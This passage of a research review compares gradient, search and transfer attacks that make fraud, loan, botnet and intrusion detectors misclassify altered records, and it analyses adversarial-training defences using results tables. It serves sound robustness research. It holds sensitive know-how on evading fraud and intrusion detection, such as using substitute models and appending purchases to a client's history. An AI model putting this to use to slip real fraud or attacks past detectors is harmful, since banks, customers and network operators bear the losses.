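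Both attacks might have done better with other settings. Ten steps are few for a gradient attack, and Zeng and colleagues don't state how many queries Square Attack could use. The PR-AUC also overstates the threat a real fraudster would pose with either attack, because the attacks alter genuine records as well as fraudulent ones. Moving genuine payments up the ranking lowers the score as much as moving frauds down, but a fraudster can't control other customers' payments.

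Square Attack produced valid records more often than CAPGD. Without any rules, 21.8% of its records on IEEE-CIS, 38.9% on LCLD and 44.0% on Sparkov were valid, compared with 0.1% or less for CAPGD. But the valid records did hardly any damage, since the PR-AUC after filtering is almost the same as without an attack. Many of them may be records that Square Attack left unchanged, so its advantage may not be real.

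One result for boosted trees suggests that relying on Square Attack alone is risky. On CCFD, Square Attack left their PR-AUC at 0.774, while HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions, reduced it to 0.002. The comparison may be unfair, because it is unclear whether HopSkipJump kept to the limit of 0.1.

### A defence that needs a search attack

Zeng and colleagues also trained their neural detector on records altered by CAPGD and attacked it again with CAPGD, using repair and the mask. The detector's PR-AUC under attack rose from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS, from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov and from 0.105 to 0.316 on LCLD.

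The loan result is somewhat suspicious because the trained detector scored higher under attack than the original detector's 0.308 without an attack. Training on altered records may have improved the detector in general. But it may also have made the network's gradients misleading to the ten-step gradient attack, which is a known way for a defence to look stronger than it is. A search attack like the one Kireev and colleagues used on their trained detectors, run with the same repair and mask, would be a good check.

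### Two halves of the same data

On IEEE-CIS, the search of Kireev and colleagues could get almost every payment past TabNet by changing three fields, while the masked attack of Zeng and colleagues produced about four feasible flips among some 11,800 test payments. The tests used different detectors and samples, but their rules may matter more, since the search could change only categories and the masked attack could make only small changes to numbers.

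The results are therefore compatible. A detector can withstand small changes to the numeric fields that a fraudster controls and still fail when the fraudster switches email domains. The low count with the mask is not evidence that the IEEE-CIS detector is safe, because the distance limit excluded the changes that worked in the other study.

The same difference affects which attack looks stronger. Search had an advantage when every change was a complete switch with its own price and the gradient attack had to round its result. The gradient attack was slightly ahead when it could make small changes to hundreds of encoded features and did not have to produce a valid record. Neither study let both attacks change amounts and categories together under the same budget and validity rules, which would be closer to what a fraudster can do.

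Stronger searches than Square Attack are also available for tables. Zeng and colleagues leave a comparison with MOEVA and CAA to future work. MOEVA is the evolutionary search that succeeded under the botnet rules where CAPGD failed. CAA runs CAPGD first, then an evolutionary search on the records where CAPGD did not succeed. *TabularBench*, a 2024 benchmark of neural networks for tables, tests with CAA and describes it as the most effective attack demonstrated on tabular models at the time.

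## Comparisons across twenty tabular models

Neither payment-fraud study tested the evolutionary search MOEVA. The fullest direct comparison of gradient and search attacks on tabular data appears to be the 2024 study by Simonetto and colleagues that introduced CAPGD. They trained five neural network architectures on each of four datasets and attacked the resulting twenty models with CAPGD, MOEVA and BF*, a graph search from work by Kulynych, Kireev and their colleagues. They also tested CAA, which combines CAPGD and MOEVA.

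### The test

The datasets differ greatly in size and in the number of relations between fields.

| Data | Features | Relations | Records attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 63 | 14 | phishing addresses |
| LCLD | 28 | 10 | loans that borrowers didn't repay |
| CTU | 756 | 360 | botnet traffic |
| WiDS | 186 | 30 | intensive-care patients who died |

Besides STG and TabNet, the architectures are TabTransformer, RLN, and VIME. TabTransformer uses attention, as TabNet does. RLN uses a learned penalty to produce very sparse networks, and VIME first learns from unlabeled records.

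Every attack could move a record by an $L_2$ distance of at most 0.5. An attack succeeded only if the altered record changed the model's decision and satisfied all the validity rules. CAPGD took ten steps from each of its two starting points, so it computed about 20 gradients per record. MOEVA ran for 100 generations of 100 new records each, or about 10,000 evaluations. BF* divided each numeric feature into 150 bins and stopped after 100 iterations.

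The next table gives the robust accuracy in percent, so the lowest figure in a row belongs to the strongest attack.

| Data | Model | No attack | CAPGD | BF* | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 93.2 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| URL | RLN | 94.4 | 12.6 | 93.8 | 23.6 | 10.8 |
| URL | VIME | 92.5 | 56.3 | 92.2 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| URL | STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 93.2 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
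| URL | TabNet | 93.4 | 19.3 | 90.9 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 61.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 38.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| LCLD | VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 52.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 49.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| CTU | RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
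| CTU | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| CTU | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| CTU | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WiDS | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 48.0 | 67.7 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| WiDS | RLN | 77.5 | 61.8 | 77.0 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| WiDS | VIME | 72.3 | 51.4 | 71.2 | 59.4 | 50.3 |
| WiDS | STG | 77.6 | 65.1 | 77.5 | 68.8 | 63.8 |
| WiDS | TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 73.1 | 13.9 | 5.3 |

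### CAPGD against MOEVA

CAPGD was stronger than MOEVA in 10 of the 20 settings and weaker in 8. Neither attack had any effect in the other 2.

Four of these wins are by less than 2 points, which is too little to trust. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, a 2025 paper from a team that includes Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, repeated the CAPGD attacks on URL, LCLD and WiDS. Its results were within 2.3 points of the originals in 14 of the 15 settings. In the other, on LCLD, CAPGD left TabTransformer at 36.9% instead of 27.1%, although both studies reported an error margin of only 0.9 points. Those margins cover variation between repeated runs of the attack within one study, but not other differences between the experiments, such as a different sample of loans. Without the four narrow wins, CAPGD leads by 8 settings to 6.

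Average robust accuracy depends mainly on the dataset. It was almost the same under CAPGD and MOEVA on URL (34.3% and 34.8%) and on LCLD (18.3% and 18.4%). CAPGD was stronger on WiDS, leaving 47.3% accuracy against MOEVA's 53.8%, while MOEVA was much stronger on CTU, leaving 65.1% against CAPGD's 95.9%. A test with two datasets like WiDS and none like CTU would have made CAPGD, the gradient attack, look clearly better.

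On LCLD, the closest of the four datasets to fraud detection, the two attacks have equal averages, but their results differ widely between models. CAPGD left VIME at 2.6%, compared with 24.1% for MOEVA, while MOEVA was clearly stronger on TabTransformer. Architecture doesn't reliably predict which attack is stronger, because CAPGD was stronger on TabTransformer for URL and WiDS.

Simonetto and colleagues also counted the records for which only one of the three separate attacks found a valid version that evaded the model. CAPGD alone succeeded on 477 records, MOEVA alone on 953 and BF* alone on 5. These figures understate MOEVA's lead over CAPGD because they leave out records on which MOEVA and BF* both succeeded but CAPGD failed. The remaining counts in their diagrams imply that MOEVA succeeded on about 1,310 records that CAPGD missed, CAPGD succeeded on about 480 that MOEVA missed, and both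 succeeded on about 6,250.

MOEVA therefore did better by number of records, even though CAPGD won more settings. Much of the difference comes from CTU. Its test data contain about 407 botnet records, and MOEVA's successes on three of the five CTU models add up to about 630, roughly half of the 1,310. The count also includes a record if any of five runs succeeded on it, which probably favours MOEVA because its results varied more between runs.

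### Why 360 linear rules stopped the gradient attack

On CTU, CAPGD never succeeded, while MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. CTU's 360 rules are all simple. One equation requires two sums of packets sent to agree, and another does the same for packets received, with 90 features in each. Another 34 rules limit the average packet to 1,500 bytes, and the other 324 put statistics in order, so that a minimum can't exceed the corresponding maximum.

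Simonetto and colleagues repeated the attack with only some of these rules in force. The table shows the robust accuracy that CAPGD left.

| Rules in force | RLN | TabNet | VIME | TabTransformer | STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| One packet equation | 97.8 | 96.1 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 34 packet-size rules | 75.3 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| 324 ordering rules | 97.2 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
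| A random tenth of the ordering rules | 85.2 | 43.0 | 11.3 | 95.1 | 95.3 |

When only the packet-size rules applied, CAPGD got every botnet record past VIME, so VIME's gradient is useful to an attacker. A single packet equation stopped the attack completely. Removing one group of rules at a time never helped CAPGD because at least one of the two equations always remained.

The repair step probably fails here because it covers only equations with a single field on the left. The packet equations have a sum on each side, so CAPGD must rely on a penalty, which rarely makes two sums exactly equal.

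MOEVA starts with copies of the original record, in which the sums already agree. A mutation that leaves those 90 fields unchanged keeps the sums equal, whereas a gradient step usually changes most of the available fields. The result for BF*, which changes one field at a time, fits this explanation. BF* reduced TabNet's robust accuracy to 13.0% even though it ignores relations between fields. Many botnet records must therefore have an evading version that differs in few enough fields to still satisfy the rules.

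A tester could rewrite each packet equation with a single field on the left so that the repair step covers it. That probably wouldn't be enough, because the ordering rules alone stopped CAPGD almost completely. Updating linked fields together, as FENCE does, looks more promising.

The rules don't explain the results for STG and TabTransformer. With only the packet-size rules, CAPGD still had no effect on STG and lowered TabTransformer's accuracy by one point, and adding MOEVA made no difference. Increasing the distance limit tenfold, to 5, lowered TabTransformer's robust accuracy to 86.5% and left STG's at 95.3%. Both models may rely mainly on features that the attacker can't change, but the experiments don't test this.

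### More gradient steps and more generations

Simonetto and colleagues also varied the effort within CAA, one component at a time. The table compares the default settings with ten times as many gradient steps and, separately, with ten times as many generations.

| Data, model | Default | 100 gradient steps | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU, RLN | 94.0 | 94.0 | 0.0 |
| CTU, VIME | 40.8 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
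| URL, VIME | 49.5 | 46.3 | 28.5 |
| URL, STG | 58.0 | 58.0 | 43.7 |
| WiDS, TabTransformer | 45.9 | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| WiDS, RLN | 60.9 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 7.9 | 6.9 | 10.5 |

On CTU, extra gradient steps had no effect, but a longer search reduced the accuracy of two more models to almost zero. RLN appeared almost perfectly robust after the default 100 generations, but its robust accuracy had already fallen to 24.1% after 200.

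The default also limited MOEVA on URL. CAPGD left VIME at 56.3% there and MOEVA left it at 56.5%, but CAA with 1,000 generations lowered it to 28.5%. MOEVA would probably have won that setting clearly if it had run longer, so the count of 10 wins to 8 partly reflects how much computation each attack received.

On WiDS, extra gradient steps lowered robust accuracy almost as much as extra generations did, in much less time. If running time grows in proportion to the number of steps or generations, 100 gradient steps take less than a minute per model and 1,000 generations take about 8 to 13 minutes. Doubling the distance limit to 1 had a much larger effect than either, lowering TabTransformer's robust accuracy on WiDS from 45.9% to 22.6%. The high robust accuracy on WiDS is therefore due in large part to the small distance limit.

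Running MOEVA for more generations made it weaker against TabTransformer on LCLD. MOEVA looks for trade-offs between evasion, distance and validity, and Simonetto and colleagues suspect that it found successful records but later discarded them to make room for others. With a population ten times larger, the success rate kept rising with the number of generations, but the search took 3.4 times as long. Saving every successful record as soon as it appears would be a simpler solution.

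### Gradient first, search on what remains

CAA works as follows:

1. Set aside records that the model already misclassifies.
2. Run CAPGD on the others.
3. Keep each altered record that evades the model, obeys the rules and stays within the distance limit.
4. Run MOEVA on the records that CAPGD failed to solve, and apply the same checks.

CAA keeps all of CAPGD's successes, so it can only match or improve on them. It is more useful to compare CAA with the better of its two components, CAPGD and MOEVA. The largest gains over the better component were on URL, where CAA left VIME at 49.5% instead of 56.3% and TabNet at 11.0% instead of 17.5%. In these cases, CAPGD and MOEVA must have succeeded on partly different records.

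Simonetto and colleagues report that CAA beat all existing attacks in 17 of the 20 settings. This total appears to include three CTU settings in which CAA tied with MOEVA. CAA was strictly better than every other attack in 14 settings.

CAA also saves time whenever CAPGD solves many records. Across all twenty models, CAPGD took a total of 73 seconds, MOEVA 28 minutes, CAA 21 minutes and BF* almost six hours. For RLN on LCLD, CAPGD solved nearly every record, and CAA took 10 seconds, compared with 50 for MOEVA. On CTU, CAPGD solved no records, so CAA took 8% to 16% longer than MOEVA alone.

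CAA's only loss was to BF*, on LCLD with STG. BF* reduced robust accuracy to 53.0%, compared with 53.6% for CAA, but took 191 seconds to CAA's 57. Giving MOEVA 1,000 generations didn't close the 0.6-point accuracy gap.

### Why graph search did badly here

In these tests, BF* barely affected any of the URL models. Their average robust accuracy was 92.7%, compared with 93.4% without an attack. In the study by Kireev and colleagues, where the attacker could change three categorical fields, graph search got almost every payment past TabNet.

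The number of possible changes is one likely reason. A payment with three categorical fields may have only a few hundred versions. A record with 63 numeric fields and 150 grid values for each has 63 × 149 = 9,387 versions that differ in one field, and about 43 million that differ in two. Fixed fields and the distance limit reduce these numbers, but a search that stops after 100 iterations still covers very few of the versions.

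The type of budget matters too. An $L_2$ limit favours many small changes over a few large ones. If the logit is roughly linear with gradient $g$, the largest possible reductions within a distance $\epsilon$ are

$$\text{one feature: }\epsilon\max_i|g_i|\qquad\text{all features: }\epsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2}$$

If the Euclidean distance limit is 0.5 and the logit has a derivative of 1 with respect to each of 25 features, lowering one feature by 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.5. Lowering all 25 by 0.1 covers the same distance but lowers the logit by 2.5. A gradient attack can make all 25 changes in one step, while a graph search has to make them separately. If the search starts by moving one feature as far as possible, it reaches the limit with that first change.

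When each category switch carries a fixed penalty, as in the payment study, the attacker does better with a few complete switches. The $L_2$ limit would normally rule these out because, if the encoded entries are 0 and 1, switching a category moves the record by $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, almost three times the limit.

BF* was also at a disadvantage because it ignores relations between fields, so some of its evading records may have failed the validity check. No experiment separates these causes. BF* did better on LCLD, where the attacker has far fewer fields to change because the lender controls 19 of the features. It lowered RLN's accuracy there from 68.3% to 38.9%.

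### Models trained to resist attacks

Simonetto and colleagues also trained all twenty models on records altered by a projected gradient attack, then attacked them with CAA. On LCLD, this training raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3% and RLN's from 0% to 63.0%, but VIME's only from 2.4% to 10.4%.

We can learn little about attacks from some of the other results. After training, TabNet recognised none of the unrepaid LCLD loans even without an attack, so CAA didn't cause its robust accuracy of 0%. A misleadingly high score is harder to spot. Robust accuracy here covers only one class, so a model that flags every record would score 100%. When Simonetto and colleagues combined the training with synthetic records generated by CT-GAN, five of the twenty models scored exactly 100%. Those models may have started to flag everything, which a tester could check by measuring false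 alarms.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports CAPGD and CAA results separately for models with and without this training, so readers can see how much the search contributes.

| Data, model | Ordinary: CAPGD | Ordinary: CAA | Trained: CAPGD | Trained: CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, RLN | 11.5 | 10.6 | 81.3 | 52.3 |
| URL, TabTransformer | 9.4 | 8.3 | 81.0 | 52.9 |
| URL, VIME | 54.4 | 47.1 | 78.8 | 67.8 |
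| LCLD, RLN | 0.2 | 0.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 36.9 | 5.6 | 70.5 | 69.9 |

For RLN on URL, adding MOEVA lowered robust accuracy by less than 1 point before the training and by 29 points after it. The training apparently made the model much better at resisting gradient attacks in particular. Its gradient may have become misleading, or it may have learned to recognise the kinds of change that gradient attacks make. On LCLD, MOEVA found few successful attacks on the trained models that CAPGD had missed, so this effect depends on the data.

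### What the benchmarks add

*TabularBench* uses CAA as its standard attack and reports results for more than 200 models. It doesn't report CAPGD and MOEVA separately, so it can't show which is stronger. It also isn't an independent check of the earlier results, because it has the same authors and, for models trained without synthetic data, its robust accuracies on the four shared datasets match the earlier ones almost exactly. The exception is STG on WiDS with ordinary training, for which the benchmark reports 50.3% and the earlier study 63.8%.

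The benchmark adds a fifth dataset, of malware, with 24,222 features and seven rules, most of which involve a large share of the features. CAA lowered accuracy there by at most 2 points, and the benchmark describes the malware models as completely robust. That seems premature, because RLN looked almost as safe on CTU until Simonetto and colleagues gave the search more generations, and the malware records have about 32 times as many features as CTU's. The malware results are all whole percentages, which suggests the test used only about 100 programs.

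*TabularBench* also compares attacks that follow validity rules with attacks that ignore them. For ordinarily trained models, it finds no relation between robustness to one kind and robustness to the other, so a tester can't rank detectors using an attack that ignores the rules.

The similarly named *TabAttackBench* covers eleven datasets and four types of model, but it doesn't compare gradient attacks with search attacks. All five of its attacks use gradients, and its random-noise baseline isn't a search attack because it doesn't use the model's output to choose between candidates. On census income and criminal-justice data, methods that limit the largest change to any feature succeeded more often than DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which try to keep the $L_2$ distance small. Carlini and Wagner's attack had only ten optimization steps in each of its ten rounds, which may have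 weakened it.

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) also leaves out search attacks. It compares CAPGD on LCLD with a new method that uses a diffusion model to move altered records closer to validity. CAPGD left robust accuracy at 30.8%, and the new method fooled the network about as well but broke the rules much less. The study measures rule violations separately from robust accuracy, so the 30.8% may include invalid records and isn't directly comparable with the results above.

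### Tabular foundation models

The newest models in these comparisons are TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two transformers pre-trained on large numbers of synthetic tables. Each takes a set of labelled records, called the context, together with the record to classify, and predicts the class without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* assumes that the attacker knows the weights and the context, so CAPGD can compute the gradient with respect to the record. The distance limit was again 0.5.

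| Data | Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| LCLD | TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| URL | TabPFNv2 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| URL | TabICL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| WiDS | TabPFNv2 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| WiDS | TabICL | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |

Adding search strengthened the attack in all six settings. On WiDS, it lowered robust accuracy by 18 points for TabPFNv2 and 8 for TabICL, compared with at most 2.4 points for the five older architectures in the same study. CTU is missing because TabPFNv2 and TabICL accept at most 500 features.

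MOEVA must be the stronger attack against TabICL on URL, although the study didn't run it alone. CAPGD succeeded on only 13.8% of the phishing addresses, and MOEVA then succeeded on another 62.7%. Doubling the number of gradient steps changed the URL results very little, but increasing the search from 50 to 200 generations more than halved robust accuracy for both models. It isn't clear whether TabICL's gradient is misleading or the validity rules stop CAPGD, because the study didn't repeat the attacks without the rules.

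The same study tested a defence that leaves the model's weights unchanged but replaces records in the context with versions altered by either CAPGD or CAA. The results on URL depend heavily on the attacks used to build and test the defence.

| Model | Attack used to build the defence | Tested with CAPGD | Tested with CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | none | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | CAPGD | 94.7 | 25.9 |
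| TabPFNv2 | CAA | 96.1 | 69.4 |
| TabICL | none | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| TabICL | CAPGD | 95.8 | 31.0 |
| TabICL | CAA | 97.0 | 75.6 |

The two versions of the defence performed almost equally well against CAPGD. Against CAA, however, the version built with CAPGD left TabPFNv2 practically as vulnerable as before, while the version built with CAA raised the model's robust accuracy by 44 points. WiDS was an exception, where the CAPGD version raised TabPFNv2's robust accuracy under CAA from 30.8% to 42.5%.

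## Attacks without access to the detector's gradient

CAPGD needs the network's weights to compute a gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes two options for an attacker who sees only scores or decisions: query-based and transfer-based attacks. In a query-based attack, such as MOEVA or Square Attack, the attacker sends altered records to the detector and keeps the changes that help. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker trains a substitute model and attacks that instead, hoping that the altered records also get past the real detector.

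### What each option costs

A search that queries the real detector gets accurate scores, but each score takes a query. At its default settings, MOEVA makes about 10,000 queries per record. Searches that receive only decisions, such as the one in *Boundary on the Table*, get less information from each query. A long series of similar records can also reveal the attack, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) studies how to distinguish such queries from legitimate ones. Success is also hard to predict, and Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that researchers still don't clearly understand what makes a gradient-free attack work under realistic constraints on tabular data.

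An attacker can avoid most of these queries by training a substitute model. In the version Biggio and colleagues described, the attacker collects their own data, gets the real detector's label for each record if possible, and trains the substitute on the result. They can then alter any number of records without further queries. The altered records stay valid because the validity rules don't depend on the model, but they may not evade the real detector.

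Suppose two features are equal in every record the attacker has collected, and the two models compute

$$\text{detector: } z=3x_1-x_2\qquad\text{substitute: }\hat z=2x_2$$

The substitute gives the same outputs as the detector on all of the attacker's data, but lowering $x_2$ by 1 lowers the substitute's logit by 2 and raises the detector's by 1. History features such as a customer's 7-day and 30-day averages often move together, so this mismatch could plausibly occur with a fraud detector.

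A search on the substitute would produce the same error, because it would use the same wrong logits. Whether an attack uses gradients or search is therefore a separate question from whether it runs on the real detector or a substitute.

According to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), even an attacker with full access may prefer a substitute model with a smoother output if the real model's output is hard to optimize.

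### Adding purchases to a client's history

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) is an early comparison of gradient and sampling attacks on bank data. Two of its four target models predicted a client's age group, one predicted whether the client would leave the bank, and one predicted credit default, so none detected fraud. Each model read a client's whole transaction history, with a merchant category code, an amount and a time for each transaction. Fursov and colleagues trained the target model on 65% of the data and a substitute model on the rest, and the attacks used only the substitute.

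The networks represent each merchant code as a learned vector, called an embedding. The gradient attack picks a transaction, shifts its vector $e$ in the direction that raises the loss, and replaces the code with the one whose vector is nearest:

$$e'=e+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_e\ell),\qquad \text{new code}=\arg\min_c\lVert e_c-e'\rVert$$

The nearest code can be a poor choice. Suppose the current code is at (0, 0) and the logit's gradient is (0.1, 1). An attacker who wants a lower logit takes a step to (−1, −1). A code at (−1.5, 0.1) is slightly nearer to that point than one at (0.3, −1.2). But switching to the first should lower the logit by only 0.05, compared with 1.17 for the second, so an attacker using a HotFlip-style estimate would pick the second.

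The sampling attack needs no gradient. A language model trained to fill in missing transactions generates about 100 plausible histories, and the attack keeps the one that most misleads the substitute detector.

Both attacks can replace past transactions or append new ones. Appending is more realistic, since a client can't rewrite the bank's records but can make another purchase. The table shows the percentage of predictions that stayed the same after each appending attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. In all but the last two columns, the target is a GRU, a network that reads the history one transaction at a time. In the last two, the target is an LSTM, a similar network, and the substitute is a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns.

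| Task | GRU substitute: sampling | GRU substitute: gradient | Target itself: sampling | Target itself: gradient | CNN substitute: sampling | CNN substitute: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, first bank dataset | 49 | 47 | 23 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Age, second bank dataset | 25 | 19 | 15 | 5 | 82 | 80 |
| Leaving the bank | 62 | 46 | 53 | 35 | 50 | 43 |
| Credit default | 73 | 44 | 80 | 14 | 65 | 64 |

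The gradient attack was stronger in every comparison, but on the first three tasks it appended four transactions while the sampling attack appended only two. On credit default, both appended six, and the gradient attack was still much stronger with the GRU substitute.

The sampling attack did better on the first three tasks when it added its two transactions one at a time, choosing the most damaging transaction each time. It left 45%, 12% and 55% of predictions unchanged, and beat the gradient attack on both age tasks with half as many added transactions.

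Switching from the target to a GRU substitute weakened the gradient attack more than the sampling attack on all four tasks. With the CNN substitute, both attacks on the second age task increased the LSTM's confidence in its original prediction on average. But on the first age task, the gradient attack did better with the CNN substitute than with the GRU one.

Fursov and colleagues say that changing about two transactions fools a model at least 80% of the time. Among their results with GRUs as both target and substitute, only the one-at-a-time search on the second age task does this. A changed prediction isn't necessarily a new error, because the model for the first age task was right only 56% of the time before the attack. Fursov and colleagues don't report how often random purchases would have changed the predictions.

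A separate network trained to recognise appended transactions was at least 96.7% accurate for both attacks. When the sampling attack replaced past transactions instead, the network's accuracy was between 42% and 66%, little better than guessing.

*FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) later applied the idea to fraud. It used a gradient-inspired attack and a substitute detector to insert fraudulent purchases into client histories from an online shopping platform, and reports that 92% to 98% went undetected. The data are private, and the substitute and target had the same design, which probably made transfer easier. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) instead trains its attack on card-fraud detectors by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

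### A competition between attackers and defenders

Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023), in *Designing an attack-defense game*, ran a competition on a model that predicts credit default from 300 transactions per client. Attackers could change up to ten of the 300. The organisers measured the damage by ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter (guessing gives 0.5).

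In the first phase, the 58 participants had access to the full GRU model, and the best attack lowered its ROC AUC from about 0.7 to 0.25. In the second phase, the leading attackers faced defended models they had never seen and lowered ROC AUC by only about 0.05 on average.

The winning attack was a beam search with random proposals, even though the gradient was available in the first phase. For each permitted change, it generated 10,000 candidate histories and kept the best 100. To make the attack work on unknown models, candidates were scored sometimes with the GRU and sometimes with an ensemble of 100 boosted-tree models. Each tree model was much less accurate than the organisers' baseline, but this didn't make the attack worse.

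Zaytsev and colleagues then compared the attacks, using a smaller search with 1,000 candidates per step and ten random changes as a control. The table gives the ROC AUC after each attack. The "averaged GRU" averages predictions over nine random subsets of the history.

| Target | No attack | Random changes | Search on GRU | Gradient of GRU | Gradient of averaged GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.396 | 0.334 | 0.661 |
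| Averaged GRU | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.705 | 0.713 | 0.698 |
| Boosted trees | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.741 | 0.702 |
| Two boosted models | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.733 |
| Five boosted models | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.747 | 0.754 | 0.743 |
| Boosted models with filter | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.756 | 0.752 | 0.743 |

When the attacker had access to the GRU, the gradient attack beat this smaller search. But on all four tree-based targets, attacks built with the GRU's gradient did less damage than random changes, and attacks built by searching on the GRU did less damage than random changes on three of the four. Attacks built with the averaged GRU's gradient beat random changes on every target, which fits the survey's point about smoother substitutes, although most of the margins are small and have no error estimates.

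Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that a truly effective attack needs access to the model, but access to a closely related model can be enough. A search on the single boosted model lowered the ROC AUC of the pair that includes it from 0.743 to 0.425.

### Transfer between card-fraud models

*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack on one model transfers to another, using the CCFD card payments. A single gradient step against a logistic regression, which moved each of the 30 features by 2.2, cut the model's recall from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds that fooled the logistic regression, 34 also fooled a random forest.

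The transfer rate of 94% applies only to records that had already fooled the first model. The 34 successes are about 35% of the nearly 100 frauds in the test set.

The changes were also large, though Fok and colleagues describe them as subtle. A step of 2.2 barely changes a payment of 19.73, but in the same record it moved one anonymised feature from −0.15 to −2.35. The total $L_2$ distance is about 12. It is unknown whether a real payment could produce such values.

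Recall also stopped falling at 56% as the step size increased further, which is odd for a logistic regression. Its logit should fall by the step size times the sum of the absolute weights, so a large enough step should get every fraud past the detector. Saturation is one possible explanation, because the attack can't move a record whose gradient has rounded to zero.

Changing a fraud's features in the same direction may well help it evade both models. In the record that Fok and colleagues print, the attack moved many of the most extreme features towards zero, the average value for all payments. But random changes of this size might also make a random forest misclassify frauds, and Fok and colleagues didn't test that.

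### Which substitutes work

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested transfer more broadly, using loan data. It took the records that CAA produced against one LCLD model and submitted them to the others. In the table below, rows are substitutes, columns are targets, and values are robust accuracy in percent.

| Substitute | RLN | STG | TabNet | TabTransformer | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
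| No attack | 68.1 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| RLN | 0.0 | 63.7 | 5.5 | 14.1 | 7.9 |
| STG | 58.0 | 52.6 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 56.4 |
| TabNet | 12.3 | 65.1 | 0.3 | 52.1 | 47.2 |
| TabTransformer | 8.4 | 59.8 | 13.8 | 5.6 | 20.5 |
| VIME | 7.6 | 62.1 | 9.3 | 14.1 | 2.8 |

RLN and VIME were good substitutes for most of the other models, and STG was a poor one. Swapping the substitute and the target also changed how well an attack transferred. Records made with TabTransformer left TabNet with 13.8% accuracy, while records made with TabNet left TabTransformer with 52.1%. On the phishing data, records made with TabPFNv2 failed against VIME, whose accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.8%.

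The substitute's data can matter as much as its design. When the substitute and the target were both TabPFNv2 and had the same labelled loans as context, the target's robust accuracy on LCLD fell to 9.2%. It was 32.6% when the substitute had a different sample of loans, and 46.0% when the substitute had only a tenth of the original context.

A stronger attack on the substitute doesn't necessarily transfer better to the target. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) tested this with malware detectors, transferring attacks from a substitute neural network to a random forest. At the smallest budget, a single-step gradient attack fooled the forest 18.9% of the time, compared with 16.0% for a multi-step projected gradient attack. The multi-step attack apparently fit the substitute's decision boundary too closely.

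*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested attacks on language models that classify network traffic and found that the type of substitute model made little difference. The average success rate was 50.5% with logistic regression as the substitute and 50.1% with boosted trees.

### Checking against random noise

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether the substitute model's gradient makes an attack more effective than the size of the change alone would. They attacked TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and the boosted-tree model XGBoost, all trained or prompted to detect network intrusions. For each target, they trained a small neural network as a substitute to reproduce the target's probabilities, ran a 50-step projected gradient attack on this substitute, and submitted the altered records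 to the target. The substitutes agreed with their targets on 98% to 99% of unaltered records.

As a control, they changed every feature by a random amount within the same $L_\infty$ limit $\epsilon$. The difference in success rates measures what the gradient adds:

$$\text{gap}=\text{attack success}-\text{random-noise success}$$

On CIC-IDS2017, a network traffic dataset, the gap between the attack's success rate and that of random noise reached 38.0 percentage points for TabPFN-2.5 and 38.5 for XGBoost. For TabICL it was 35.1 points at $\epsilon=0.05$ but only 0.6 at $\epsilon=0.5$, where random noise fooled the model almost as often as the attack did. Judging the attack only by its high success rate at $\epsilon=0.5$ would therefore have overstated how much the gradient contributed.

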